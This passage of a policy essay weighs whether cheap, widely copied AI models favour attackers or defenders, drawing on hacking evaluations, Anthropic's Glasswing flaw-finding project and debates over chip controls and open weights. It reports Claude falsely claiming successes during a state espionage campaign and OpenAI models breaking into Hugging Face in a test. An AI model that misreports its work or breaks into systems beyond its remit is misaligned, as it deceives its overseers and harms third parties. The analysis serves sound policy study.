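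By 2026 the open-weight developers were not far behind on general ability. TechInformed reports that in February the three companies Anthropic had just accused all had models in the top 15 of a performance ranking by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. According to CNN Chile, a US government testing centre judged Zhipu's GLM-5.3 to be the most capable open-weight model so far at hacking. Anthropic says that Zhipu distilled hacking skills from American models while developing GLM-5.3, and that users can easily get round the model's safeguards.

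The testing centre compared GLM-5.3 with other open-weight models and did not estimate how many months it trails the private ones. The gap in general ability may be a poor guide, because a developer can train a model heavily for one skill. A model that is a year behind on most things could be only a few months behind on finding flaws in software, or the other way round.

### Training the same ability again for less

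Even if nobody stole, imitated or published a model, others could eventually afford to train one as good. Pilz and colleagues split the reason into two parts. Chips get cheaper for the amount of work they do, so an investment of i dollars buys more calculations. Better methods of training then get more out of each calculation. If h is the number of calculations that the money buys, and a gives the performance that those calculations produce, then

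performance = a(h(i))

Both functions improve over time. The table applies four estimates of how quickly they do so to an imaginary model that costs $100 million to train today, assuming that past rates continue. The first two rows use training prices, and the last two combine progress in methods with a doubling of chip performance per dollar every two years.

| Evidence | Fall in cost per year | Years until it costs $1 million | Years until it costs $10,000 |
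|---|---|---|---|
| An image-recognition model, 2017 to 2021: from $1,000 to $5 | 3.8 times | 3.5 | 7 |
| A model as good as GPT-3, 2020 to 2022: a tenth of the price, by one company's claim | 3.2 times | 4 | 8 |
| Image recognition, 2012 to 2022, plus cheaper chips | 3.6 times | 3.6 | 7 |
| Image recognition, 2012 to 2019, plus cheaper chips | 2.4 times | 5 | 10 |

The last two rows measure progress at nearly the same task over different periods, and that alone changes the last column by three years. Most of the evidence is also about image recognition. For language models, *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimates that better methods halve the necessary computing about every eight months, though the true time could be anywhere from 5 to 14 months. Over five years, the necessary computing would fall by a factor of about 4,000 at the fast end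 of that range but only about 20 at the slow end, before counting cheaper chips.

Estimates also disagree because they measure different things. Some measure how well a model predicts text, while others use exam scores, which can jump after a small improvement in the model. Some count only the cost of the final training run. A newcomer who builds on a published model or on another model's answers pays even less, and that fall in cost can be classed as either progress in training or copying.

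Developers can slow the fall in cost by keeping their methods secret. OpenAI published details of GPT-2's design, data and methods in 2019 but almost none for GPT-4 in 2023. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) explains why methods are harder to guard than weights. A file of weights is large and sits in known places, whereas someone may be able to pass on a method in a few lines of code or a short conversation, and employees take methods with them when they change jobs. Keeping methods from the strongest states might require isolated buildings and limits on staff travel, which few researchers would accept willingly.

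### The leader stays ahead

Pilz and colleagues point out that cheaper training has two effects at once. Through the "access effect", a given level of performance costs less each year, so more people can afford it. Through the "performance effect", a given budget buys better performance each year, so the biggest spenders' models also improve.

If training becomes 3.5 times cheaper each year, a small company with $1 million needs about 3.7 years to match a model that cost $100 million at the start. If the market leader still has $100 million at that point, it can train a model that would have cost $10 billion at the start, so it is still ahead by a factor of 100. Leaders have also raised their budgets, from about $4.6 million for GPT-3 in 2020 to perhaps $100 million for GPT-4 three years later, so their lead has tended to grow.

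Even if copying helps the weak, the strong keep some advantages. In a direct contest, such as trading shares, having the better model matters most, and the richer side can expect to have it. The strong are also likely to discover a dangerous ability first, which gives them some time to prepare.

But many kinds of harm require only a model that is good enough, even if someone else has a better one. A person who wants advice on a known poison gains nothing from a model's ability to design a new one. Pilz and colleagues accept this for biology in particular, where even a very capable model may not find a cure for what a weaker one helped to make. They also note that some dangerous abilities may never have been expensive. AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes, took about a thousandth of the computing used to train GPT-3. A university department could afford a tool on that scale, so the high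 cost of training general models would not keep such tools scarce.

The leaders' advantage also shrinks when performance on a task has a ceiling, because everyone else catches up once the leaders reach it. By the early 2000s, for example, computers could read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy, and more money could not improve that by much.

### What a thief could do with a copy

A thief who steals a model's weights and keeps them secret has to run the model on private hardware. Once weights are public, any company with servers can offer the model to customers, who need only a few dollars and an internet connection to use it.

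In a short blog post, *Why Steal Model Weights?*, Banerjee doubts that a thief could make much money from a stolen model. A country such as Russia lacks the chips to undercut OpenAI's prices, and another state might not pay much for a stolen model if a free one is only a few months behind it. He thinks a stolen model would be worth most if its developer had not released it yet and it could speed up the thief's own AI research, which would mainly benefit a state with a serious AI programme. A thief might also want a model without safeguards, for surveillance or weapons work. Publishing the stolen model would be a poor move for a government, because the developer could probably recognise it and the theft would become a diplomatic scandal, though an activist would care less about that.

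Publication does more for the weak, but how much depends on how much work they want the model to do. Suppose, with invented round numbers, that a server costs $40 an hour to rent and can run 50 copies of the model at once. A person who wants advice could rent a whole server for 200 hours for $8,000, and would probably share one for much less. A group that wants 10,000 copies working day and night for a month, perhaps to attack computers all over the world, would need 200 servers, which would cost about $5.8 million to rent. Buying those servers at $400,000 each would cost $80 million, roughly what it cost to train GPT-4.

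Cheap copying therefore helps a lone person seeking advice much more than the organiser of a large campaign, who must still pay a lot to run many copies. A single copy may be enough if the harm needs only good advice, as some biological misuse might, and the defender's thousands of chips do not directly help in that case. When the harm comes from volume, the side with more chips, usually the richer side, can run more copies. Pilz and colleagues suggest that large developers could use this advantage for defence even after rivals have matched the quality of their models.

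The price of running a model with a given ability is also falling, and on most estimates faster than the price of training one. In 2025 Epoch AI found that the price of running one had been falling by a factor of nine to 900 a year, depending on the task. Even at the slowest rate, a bill of $5.8 million would fall to about $72,000 in two years. The hardware bottleneck applies to the newest models, but it may not last long for any particular one. Defenders' costs fall at the same rate if they use the same models.

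### Comparisons with germs and codes

People who worry about published models often compare them with pathogens, and it's true that nobody can recall either of them. But a contagious pathogen needs only people to infect, whereas a published model spreads only when people choose to download it, and it does nothing until somebody supplies chips, electricity and a task. A government trying to stop its use can therefore, in principle, find a building full of servers or ask a cloud company who is renting them. That helps against large campaigns but hardly at all against one person with a small model at home.

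A model file can last for as long as anyone keeps it, whereas an outbreak can die out, and vaccination eradicated smallpox outside the laboratory. But smallpox would be as deadly today as in 1900, or worse now that few people are vaccinated. An old model becomes much less useful for attack once defenders have better ones, except in tasks where the defence has not improved.

AI models spread more like encryption, the use of codes to keep messages secret. For decades the US government treated strong encryption as a weapon and restricted its export. In 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free program that encrypted email, and it soon spread abroad. Investigators pursued him for three years and then dropped the case. Meanwhile, supporters printed the program's code as a book, because the export rules did not cover books. By 2000 the government had given up most of the restrictions.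 The methods were public, ordinary computers could run them, and businesses wanted them.

AI models share the first and last of those features but not the second. A program like PGP ran on any home computer of the 1990s, while the best models of 2026 need more than a home computer. A government that wants to control AI could therefore try to control the computers that run it as well as the file, at least until running costs fall far enough.

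The larger difference is that encryption mainly protects the people who use it, while an AI model can help to attack as well as to defend. Encryption also hides criminals from the police, but one person's strong encryption does not break another's. Its spread was a defeat for American intelligence agencies and a gain for almost everybody with a bank account. The history of encryption therefore shows that software is hard to contain, but not that the spread of AI models will turn out equally well.

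A better parallel for the dangerous side is a set of hacking tools that the US National Security Agency lost. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published them in April 2017, and within three months other attackers had used one of them in two worldwide attacks, WannaCry and NotPetya. The White House estimated that NotPetya alone did $10 billion in damage. The agency could not recall the tool, just as a developer cannot recall a published model. But the tool relied on one flaw in Windows, which Microsoft had repaired a month before the tools were published, and it was useless against anyone who had installed the repair. No single repair can make a published model harmless, but the model can also help defenders find and repair new flaws.

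## Whether AI hacking tools help attackers or defenders

Hacking is currently the best test of the cheap-weapons argument, because attackers and defenders can use the same AI models and some of the results are public. Many people think attackers had the advantage even before AI. In *Attack vs. Defense in Nation-State Cyber Operations* (2017), the security writer Bruce Schneier gives two main reasons: modern networks are very complex, and an attacker can choose when and how to strike, while a defender has to prepare for every kind of attack. He thinks the contest is more even when governments attack each other, because such operations take much more than finding a flaw. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) reports that scholars lean towards the view that attack is easier but have reached no consensus.

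Rebecca Slayton (2017), in *Why Cyber Operations Do Not Always Favor the Offense*, argues that nobody can answer the question for hacking in general. She compares what each side gains, after costs:

(benefit of attack − cost of attack) against (benefit of defence − cost of defence)

All four quantities depend on who is fighting and what they want. Slayton accepts that if both sides search for flaws scattered at random, complexity helps the attacker, because a larger program has more flaws. But a well-run organisation can check software before releasing it, see the whole of its own system, and install repairs promptly. She thinks defences have mostly failed because of bad management, and attackers have mostly succeeded because their aims were simple, such as stealing a file, which is much easier than secretly sabotaging a machine.

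Her main case is Stuxnet, the malware that the United States and Israel used to damage Iran's uranium enrichment machines. She judges that it probably cost the attackers more than it cost Iran, and that it delayed the Iranian programme by less than three months. Spying was the largest expense, because the attackers had to learn how engineers ran the plant, and much of that knowledge was tacit. Even so, the fate of the programme was worth far more to both sides than what they spent. Brandon Valeriano, who reviewed her longer article *What Is the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance?* for ISSF, thinks Stuxnet is probably an outlier but agrees that defenders' skill is important.

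One unusual operation can't establish what sabotage normally costs. Slayton's finding that both sides spent mainly on skilled people, not technology, is more useful for thinking about AI. A model that can do some of those people's work lowers the largest cost for both attackers and defenders.

### Tests on undefended networks

Since 2023, the UK government's AI Security Institute has tested how well AI models can hack. Its simpler tests are puzzles in which a model must break into a small system and retrieve a hidden item. No model could complete the expert-level puzzles before April 2025. A year later, Claude Mythos Preview completed them 73% of the time, according to the institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. Anthropic had announced this model, a forerunner of Mythos 5, on 7 April 2026.

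A real attack involves many steps across many computers, so the institute also built a simulated company network called The Last Ones. Taking it over requires 32 steps, which the institute thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview took over the whole network in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Mythos Preview failed on a second simulation, Cooling Tower, which includes the kind of computers that control industrial machinery.

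Within weeks the institute received a newer version of the same model, which completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten. The AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in three of ten. With so few attempts, the gap between six and three could easily be luck, and The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* describes the two models as similarly capable.

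The Cooling Tower result is only weak evidence against Slayton's view that physical sabotage is expensive, because the simulation must have contained everything a model needed to succeed, whereas the makers of Stuxnet had to find out how a secret plant worked.

The institute also estimates the longest hacking tasks that the best models complete 80% of the time, measuring length by how long an expert would take. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, which means the length grows nearly sixfold a year rather than threefold. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did better than either trend predicted. However, the institute has only six tasks that take an expert eight hours or more, and the two models solved almost all of them, so it can't tell how much more they can do.

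The simulated networks had no staff watching for intruders. The models started with access to the network and were not penalised for setting off alarms. The AI Security Institute therefore concludes only that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended networks once it is inside. The institute plans to add active defences to later tests. The results so far are good evidence that attacking has become cheaper, but testing whether AI helps attackers more than defenders would require a defender who also has the model.

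### Giving defenders the model first

Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to about 50 organisations that build or maintain important software, including Amazon's cloud business, so that they could search their own code for security flaws. In June it added roughly 150 more in 15 countries, CyberScoop reports. It did not release the model to the public because, according to *Expanding Project Glasswing*, neither Anthropic nor, as far as it knew, any other developer had safeguards that could reliably prevent misuse for hacking.

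OpenAI also launched a security tool, Aardvark, in late 2025, and Amazon and Microsoft use AI agents to find and repair flaws in their own software, according to TechInformed's *Anthropic adds AI vulnerability scanning to Claude Code*. Giving defenders a model first raises D in the flaw-finding formula without changing A, so attackers should find fewer usable flaws.

Finding flaws has become easy. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that in the project's first weeks, the partners found more than 10,000 flaws that they rated high or critical, the two most serious grades. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of the world's web traffic, found 2,000 flaws, including 400 serious ones. CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reports that the partners had verified at least 129,000 flaws of all grades by July. Anthropic thinks the true number is at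 least five times higher, because only 33 organisations supplied figures.

Using AI to find weaknesses in one's own code can be very cheap. Nine British government organisations spent a month using AI to search code they had already published. They found 407 weaknesses for £13,000 in model fees, or about £32 each, according to the Government Cyber Coordination Centre's *When AI Leaves the Lab*. They repaired all the critical ones and saw no sign that anyone had exploited any of them. The £13,000 excludes the participants' time, which probably cost more than the model.

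But defenders did not have this advantage to themselves for long. Anthropic expected rivals to release equally capable models within six to twelve months, according to the legal technology company HaystackID, yet GPT-5.5 was already close by May. Open-weight models are further behind, but the AI Security Institute found that their lag on hacking tasks had shrunk since 2025, when it was six to ten months. A head start of a few months helps only if defenders can fix most of the flaws they find in that time.

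### From a flaw to an installed repair

After a software flaw is found, someone has to confirm that it is real, report it to the software's maintainers, and persuade them that it matters. The maintainers then have to write a repair, make sure it breaks nothing else, and release it. The flaw stays dangerous until every user has installed the repair. AI has made finding flaws much faster, and it can draft repairs, but people still have to do most of the other work.

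An attacker waits for fewer people than a defender does. After finding a flaw, he has to turn it into a working attack, reach a target that has the flaw, and get something worth having. He doesn't need permission, and he can stop searching as soon as one attack works. His work slows down later, when he has to understand an unfamiliar network or collect a ransom without getting caught.

Anthropic also searches open-source software, which is often maintained by volunteers and whose code anyone may read and use. Its public dashboard (Anthropic, 2026) lists the following counts of flaws that Claude models found over the twelve months to 2 November 2026.

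| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 37,966 |
| Checked by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers, including 3,225 without an outside check | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Repaired | 629 |
| Repair installed by users | Not counted |

Maintainers had repaired only about 12% of the flaws reported to them. In May the share was 14%, or 75 of 530, though that count covered only serious flaws. Anthropic said then that many reports were recent and that it expected many more repairs soon. That explanation is less convincing six months later, although new reports have kept arriving. The outside firms had also confirmed about 4,100 more flaws than they had reported. Maintainers already knew about some of these, but Anthropic lacked the capacity to report many of the others.

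Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, a company that sells information about software flaws, noted in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026) that the dashboard showed 421 repairs in early September. Maintainers added about 208 more in the next eight weeks. At that pace, they would need more than three years to repair everything Anthropic had already reported.

Some of the backlog is less alarming than its size suggests, because many of these flaws are minor or are not security flaws at all. Garrity found that Claude had rated 91.5% of a set of flaws as serious, while the maintainers rated only 51.3% that highly. According to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), the maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 reports from Anthropic's newer scanning service, judged six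 to be minor, and had not yet assessed the other nine. False alarms still delay real repairs, because busy volunteers have to read a mistaken report before rejecting it. Some maintainers have asked Anthropic to slow down.

VulnCheck counts only 217 repairs, a figure that *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) publicised. The figure comes from Anthropic's more detailed public ledger and is probably too low, since VulnCheck found 442 officially catalogued flaws it could credit to Anthropic. Nobody outside the company has explained the difference between 217 and 629. On either count, maintainers had repaired only a small fraction of the flaws.

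Companies that maintain their own code can fix flaws faster, because they employ the people who write the fixes and don't have to persuade a stranger that the flaw exists. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview. Customers of an Anthropic security product fixed more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks.

Even so, large software makers do not yet appear to be near saturation. By October, the Glasswing partners and Anthropic had found about 135,000 flaws, over 33,000 of them serious, but had released only about 9,300 fixes, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti*. If each fix repaired one flaw, at least 23,000 serious flaws remained. The actual number may be lower, because one fix can repair several flaws.

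The Firefox results are another reason for doubt. Mozilla had searched an earlier version of the browser with Claude Opus 4.6, and Mythos Preview then found more than ten times as many flaws. A company may fix every flaw one model can find and still be exposed to the next model. It would be a better sign of saturation if a new, stronger model found hardly any flaws.

### Shorter deadlines

People who find software flaws have usually given the makers about 90 days to fix them before publishing the details. Help Net Security's *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* (2026) reports that Anthropic will cut this period to 30 days for serious flaws reported from January 2027. Anthropic says it is doing this because different models increasingly find the same flaws, so a flaw no longer stays secret for months.

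If that is right, it weakens Rescorla's case against searching for flaws, because each repair is more likely to remove a flaw that an attacker would have used. But a flaw that a defender finds and doesn't repair is also more likely to be known to an attacker already, so the overlap helps defenders who repair flaws quickly and harms those who don't.

A shorter deadline may make maintainers fix flaws faster, but it doesn't make users install the fixes. Anthropic reported in May that serious flaws took two weeks to fix on average. That average presumably leaves out flaws that hadn't yet been fixed, including the slowest cases, and it doesn't count the time users take to install a fix.

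Suppose that attackers learn of a software flaw only when its patch is released, and that they need 30 days to build a working attack. A company that installs the patch in three days is safe, while a clinic that takes 60 days is exposed for 30. If AI cuts the attackers' work to one day, the company is exposed for two days and the clinic for 59. Writing the patch sooner would help neither, because the danger starts only when the patch is released.

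The WannaCry attack disrupted about a third of hospital trusts in England, although a fix had been available for two months. Many hospitals run old equipment that they cannot switch off for long, and they can update some of it only after the manufacturer has tested the change. Anthropic will negotiate longer deadlines for software in critical infrastructure and other software that is hard to update. This is sensible, but it means a flaw may stay open longest where an attack would do the most harm.

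### Who has used AI in attacks

In the best-known AI-assisted attack, hackers whom Anthropic believed the Chinese state was sponsoring used Claude to spy on organisations around the world (*Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, 2025). Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work against about 30 targets, according to the Washington Examiner's *State-sponsored Chinese hackers used American AI technology to carry out cybercrimes* (2025). The targets included government agencies, large technology companies, banks and chemical manufacturers, and the hackers got into a small number of them (Qasim, *AI misuse fears grow after Anthropic reports China-linked cyber campaign*, 2025).

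A state agency could have attacked 30 organisations without AI by assigning more staff. AI reduced the labour needed for an attack on that scale. Claude also sometimes claimed successes it had not achieved, so the operators had to check its work, which experienced hackers can do. A beginner might believe the false report, as some beginners in the Boston laboratory trial probably believed wrong advice about biology.

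Criminals with few resources have used AI too. Anthropic's threat report of August 2025 described one who used Claude to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including health care providers and emergency services. He demanded ransoms that were sometimes over $500,000. He may have been quite skilled, but AI let him do work that would normally have needed a team. Another criminal sold ransomware for $400 to $1,200 a copy and apparently could not have written it without Claude's help. His case is better evidence that AI gives people an ability they lacked, and he passed that ability on to his customers at a low price.

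We can't tell from these cases whether states or petty criminals use AI more. Anthropic sees only what people do with its own models, and it chooses which cases to publish. Someone who runs an open-weight model on a private computer won't appear in any company's report. Investigators often struggle to find out who carried out a hack, let alone which software they used.

VulnCheck credits Anthropic with finding 442 flaws, and knows of only two that attackers have exploited. It takes this as a sign that Anthropic exaggerated the danger. But the number would also be low if Anthropic's project had achieved its aim of helping defenders find these flaws first, or if attackers were doing well enough with older flaws that users had never repaired. The count leaves out flaws that attackers found for themselves and kept secret.

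### Strong and weak defenders

So far, I think AI has helped strong defenders more than weak ones. Large companies got the best models first and employ people who can act on the results. Volunteers who maintain open-source software got thousands of reports and much less help dealing with them, though Anthropic now offers free scanning and six months' free use of Claude to those who qualify. Small firms and clinics rarely write their own software, so a list of flaws doesn't help them much. They benefit when someone else fixes the software they use and the fix reaches their machines.

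It is harder to tell which attackers have gained more. A lone criminal who could not write ransomware before has gained more, relative to his starting point, than an intelligence agency that already had hundreds of hackers. The agency may still have gained more in total, because it can run many copies of a model and has the patience and knowledge to use what the copies find. Neither group has shown that AI lets a weak actor overpower a strong state, and the criminal's victims in 2025 included clinics and emergency services, which are themselves weak.

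This only partly fits the argument about cheap weapons. Cheap hacking has helped some weak actors attack, as the argument implies, but the available evidence doesn't show that the strongest lose most. A powerful state can lose a great deal if its hospitals and water companies are easy to attack, but a poor state also has hospitals, and fewer engineers to protect them.

Anthropic is the most optimistic about the long run. It expects developers to use models like Mythos Preview to catch flaws before they release software, and it hopes hacking will become "far less prevalent". Slayton's account partly supports this, since she regards checking software before release as one of the defender's main advantages. Anthropic is also selling the tools it expects developers to use, but it is frank about the danger in the meantime, when people find flaws quickly and repair them slowly.

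Schneier's general view of hacking supports a more pessimistic forecast. If attack is easier because networks are complex and attackers choose their moment, better tools on both sides need not change that. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (June 2026), he complained that almost none of the flaws had been repaired and that Anthropic was asking people to trust figures they could not check. He also denied that Mythos Preview was better than other models at finding flaws. The British government's trial partly supports him, since its participants learned that many leading models search code about equally well when set up properly. If so, restricting one model gives defenders less of a lead than Anthropic hoped, because attackers can already search with another.

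Both forecasts may come true for different people. Web browsers and phones mostly install security fixes automatically, and a company that runs its software on its own servers can fix it for all its customers at once. For these systems, AI that finds flaws early could well leave attackers with few to exploit. A hospital with a fifteen-year-old scanner, whose manufacturer has stopped issuing updates, won't benefit from a fix to the current model. It has to isolate the scanner from the rest of its network or buy a new one.

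## Keeping dangerous AI scarce, or preparing for its spread

A government that fears the misuse of AI can try to limit who gets a dangerous model, or it can prepare for many people having one. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) call this preparation "adaptation" in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*. They also want governments to limit access. Adapting to terrorists who use AI to attack a power grid, for example, could mean international agreements to catch hackers, faster software repair, and backup power for hospitals. People who work on the problem disagree about how much to rely on each approach and how much freedom to give up for it.

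### Treating chips like uranium

Nonproliferation policy tries to limit how many actors hold a dangerous capability. Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google CEO Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang set out a detailed plan for applying it to AI in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They expect great powers to restrain each other by threatening to sabotage any AI project that alarms them. Terrorists and small pariah states are less predictable, so the plan is to keep dangerous AI out of their hands.

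Keeping dangerous AI scarce starts with computing hardware, because few companies can make the most advanced AI chips and a model's performance depends heavily on how much computing went into it. Sellers would need a licence that records where each chip goes, and inspectors would check that it stayed there. A chip could also estimate its own location from signal delays and shut down if somebody moved it to the wrong country. Developers would guard their weights against terrorists and disaffected employees, but not against the strongest states. Hendrycks and colleagues think guarding against those states would take years and drive away the foreign researchers on whom American companies depend. Companies that sell access to a model would check who their customers are, and would be partly liable if a customer used the model to cause great harm.

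The record with nuclear weapons supports the plan. No terrorist group has built a nuclear bomb, partly because governments guard enriched uranium and plutonium. Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, thinks AI will not follow that pattern. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), she separates policies aimed at the most advanced models from policies aimed at a fixed level of ability, such as being able to help a beginner make a known pathogen. The most advanced models cost more every year, but any fixed ability gets cheaper. She imagines a world in which a nuclear bomb needs less and less uranium. Inspectors at first have to watch only a few large facilities, but eventually they have to watch anyone with a big enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains a little uranium.

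Suppose that training a model with some dangerous ability takes 10,000 chips and three months today. The central estimate for language models is that better methods halve the necessary computing every eight months. At that rate, in five years 55 of the same chips could do the same training in three months. At the slow end of the estimates it would take about 500 chips, and at the fast end two or three. Inspectors would be very unlikely to miss 10,000 chips in one building, but 55 would fit into a couple of cabinets.

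In the April 2025 version of their paper, Hendrycks and colleagues call nonproliferation "not a permanent solution" and say it would give governments time to protect infrastructure and stockpile equipment, although Toner reads them as wanting to block access indefinitely. The two sides therefore disagree more about the tools than the goal. Toner thinks chip controls are useless against someone with eight chips in a basement, but are a realistic way to limit who can build the enormous clusters that train the best models.

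Pan and Cheng (2025), in *Unleashing AI for Peace*, also conclude that controls based on nuclear inspections are no longer enough. They suggest taxing AI developers and users according to a model's assessed contribution to the risk from weapons of mass destruction, much as a carbon tax is based on emissions. This would give companies a reason to add safeguards without a regulator having to specify them. But carbon does its damage gradually, so a government can correct a carbon tax set at the wrong rate, whereas it can't undo the release of one very dangerous model. Pan and Cheng accept that it may be impossible to put exact numbers on these risks.

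### A joint American and Chinese limit

Any plan to keep AI scarce needs China's cooperation, because Chinese companies publish many of the best open-weight models. Hendrycks and colleagues think self-interest could be enough to secure it. After the Soviet Union collapsed, the United States paid to secure Russian uranium and chemical weapons, because loose weapons material threatened everyone. They hope that if the United States tracks its chips as carefully as weapons material, China will do the same. They also propose an international agreement, inspired by the Biological Weapons Convention, not to publish the weights of any model that matches an expert virologist.

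In *AI risks from non-state actors*, Chan suggests shared rules on what models may do in biology, chemistry and hacking, so that attackers can't switch to the more permissive country's models. He also suggests exchanging information about people who try to misuse the models, and setting up a hotline in case an attacker tries to frame one country for an attack on the other. His essay opens a collection by members of an unofficial dialogue between the Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University in Beijing.

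Zheng Lefeng, a Chinese contributor, agrees that the two countries' interests overlap but doubts that an agreement between them would be enough, because the nuclear system relied on control of scarce materials, whereas businesses everywhere already have AI models and computing power. Attackers would use whichever country had the weakest rules. Michael O'Hanlon, an American contributor, adds that computers and biological laboratories lack the large, distinctive buildings that make arms control easier. But Hendrycks and colleagues say that satellites can easily spot an undeclared data centre. Both claims can be true, because training the best models takes a huge data centre, while a published model can run on a server that fits in a cupboard.

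The two governments would also give up different things. A promise not to publish certain weights would require very little change from American companies that keep their models private, but Chinese companies have built their reputations on publishing theirs. Because the United States already restricts chip sales to China, Chinese officials might suspect that a safety agreement was another way to hold their country back. Qi Haotian, another Chinese contributor, warns against rules that widen the technology gap between countries.

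Breaches of a limit on publishing AI models would be easier to detect than breaches of the ban on germ weapons. The Soviet Union broke that ban in secret for nearly twenty years, but nobody can publish a model in secret, and anyone could download and test it. However, by the time they discovered the breach, it would be too late to recall the model. The limit also wouldn't cover models that states kept for themselves.

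### Whether the advice of 1969 carries over

In 1969, Meselson advised American officials not to build germ weapons. They could accept this because they thought nuclear weapons already served most of the same purposes, and anthrax warheads had no civilian market. AI developers build models that can find software flaws or explain virology because programmers and drug companies will pay for those abilities. They then try to stop other customers from using the same abilities to do harm. If developers followed Meselson's advice and didn't build these models, they would give up most of the models' value.

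Part of Meselson's reasoning still applies. Like the great powers in his argument, the leading AI companies are likely to develop a dangerous ability first and make it easier for others to copy. But a developer achieves less by holding back when rivals are close behind, as OpenAI was when Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview.

The bottlenecks also differ. Physics sets a minimum amount of uranium or plutonium for a bomb, and few ordinary businesses need either in a form suitable for weapons. Model weights have no such bottleneck. Chips are in between. Very few factories can make them, but companies all over the world use them for ordinary work, and the number needed for a given ability keeps falling.

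Nixon gave up germ weapons but kept research on defence. The nearest equivalent for AI would be for a developer to publish a general model that lacks expert virology. Bernardi and colleagues mention methods for removing such knowledge, but point out that this might also hinder students and the scientists who fight disease. Someone could probably restore the knowledge by training the model on published biology papers, but that takes more skill than downloading a file. The most dangerous virology is a small part of what people want from a chatbot, so giving it up would be much closer to the sacrifice Nixon made. Doing the same for hacking would be harder, because the ability to find flaws is part of being good at programming.

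### The open letters of July 2026

In the summer of 2026 a Chinese open-weight model, Kimi K3, performed nearly as well as the best American models. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026), this prompted American technology companies to campaign in defence of open weights. Some US officials were reportedly considering banning American businesses from using Chinese open-weight models. Fortune's *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (2026) reports that Greg Brockman of OpenAI told journalists on 23 July that "having more models is a good thing", though he did not directly oppose a ban.

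The next day Microsoft and dozens of other companies published an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) reports that Google and OpenAI, which sell mostly closed models, signed over the following weekend. The letter had 235 signatories, according to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026), but Anthropic was not among them.

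The letter mainly argues against concentrated power. If everyone depends on a few closed models, each is a single point of failure, and outsiders may not notice when it goes wrong. A company that runs an open model on its own machines keeps control of its data and can't be locked in to one supplier. Defenders also need models comparable to those attackers use. This argument applies the hopeful half of Orwell's rule to business, in that cheap tools protect people from whoever would otherwise monopolise them. The letter admits that developers lose control of weights once they release them and that modified copies are hard to trace.

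The letter gives no figures, and many of its signatories would profit if its advice were followed. Nvidia, for instance, sells chips to people who run open models. But an incident that July gives the letter some support. OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, which hosts open models, during an internal hacking test. Mishcon de Reya's *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models* points out that open weights played no part in the break-in. Keeping weights private evidently doesn't guarantee that a developer controls its models, though OpenAI could at least switch these off.

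Publishing weights is only a partial check on the largest companies, however, because they would still own far more chips than their customers do.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied on 27 July in *Our position on open-weights models* (2026). He said the company had never advocated a ban, and that preventing American businesses from using these models would not stop attackers, who are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He wanted tighter controls on chips for China, action against large-scale distillation, and compulsory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. He also disputed the letter's assumption that wide access helps defenders more than attackers. He fears that in biology it helps attackers more, because an attacker with a good enough model might work quickly while defence takes years.

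Compulsory testing would affect open models more than closed ones. If a closed model fails, its developer can add filters and watch for misuse. Users can remove the safeguards from an open model, so a failed test might leave no safe way to publish it. Anthropic says new training methods may make open models safer. It also accepts that testing would have to be global, since a dangerous model could be released to everyone from a country without tests. The law firm Mishcon de Reya is also suspicious of Anthropic's reply because Anthropic sells its models to the US government for defence. The firm argues that Anthropic therefore objects to the wrong state having the capability, which may be sound American policy but isn't an argument about safety.

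A different letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, appeared on 28 July, signed by 1,324 employees of leading AI companies, including Amodei. Willison reports that the signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Their proposal concerns how fast the best models improve, so falling prices for older abilities would not undermine it in the way Toner describes. A slower frontier would delay the first appearance of a dangerous ability, but other developers might then copy that ability as quickly as before.

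### Resilience without emergency powers

The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan think that strict limits on AI would greatly restrict freedom and achieve little. In a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that a measure needs stronger justification the more it acts before anyone has demonstrated the harm, restricts people other than the wrongdoers, and bypasses ordinary lawmaking. An emergency order against publishing model weights would probably do all three. They regard export controls on chips as modest by comparison. They also fear that powers to impose strict limits would grow, because people would demand similar restrictions on each new technology with dangerous uses.

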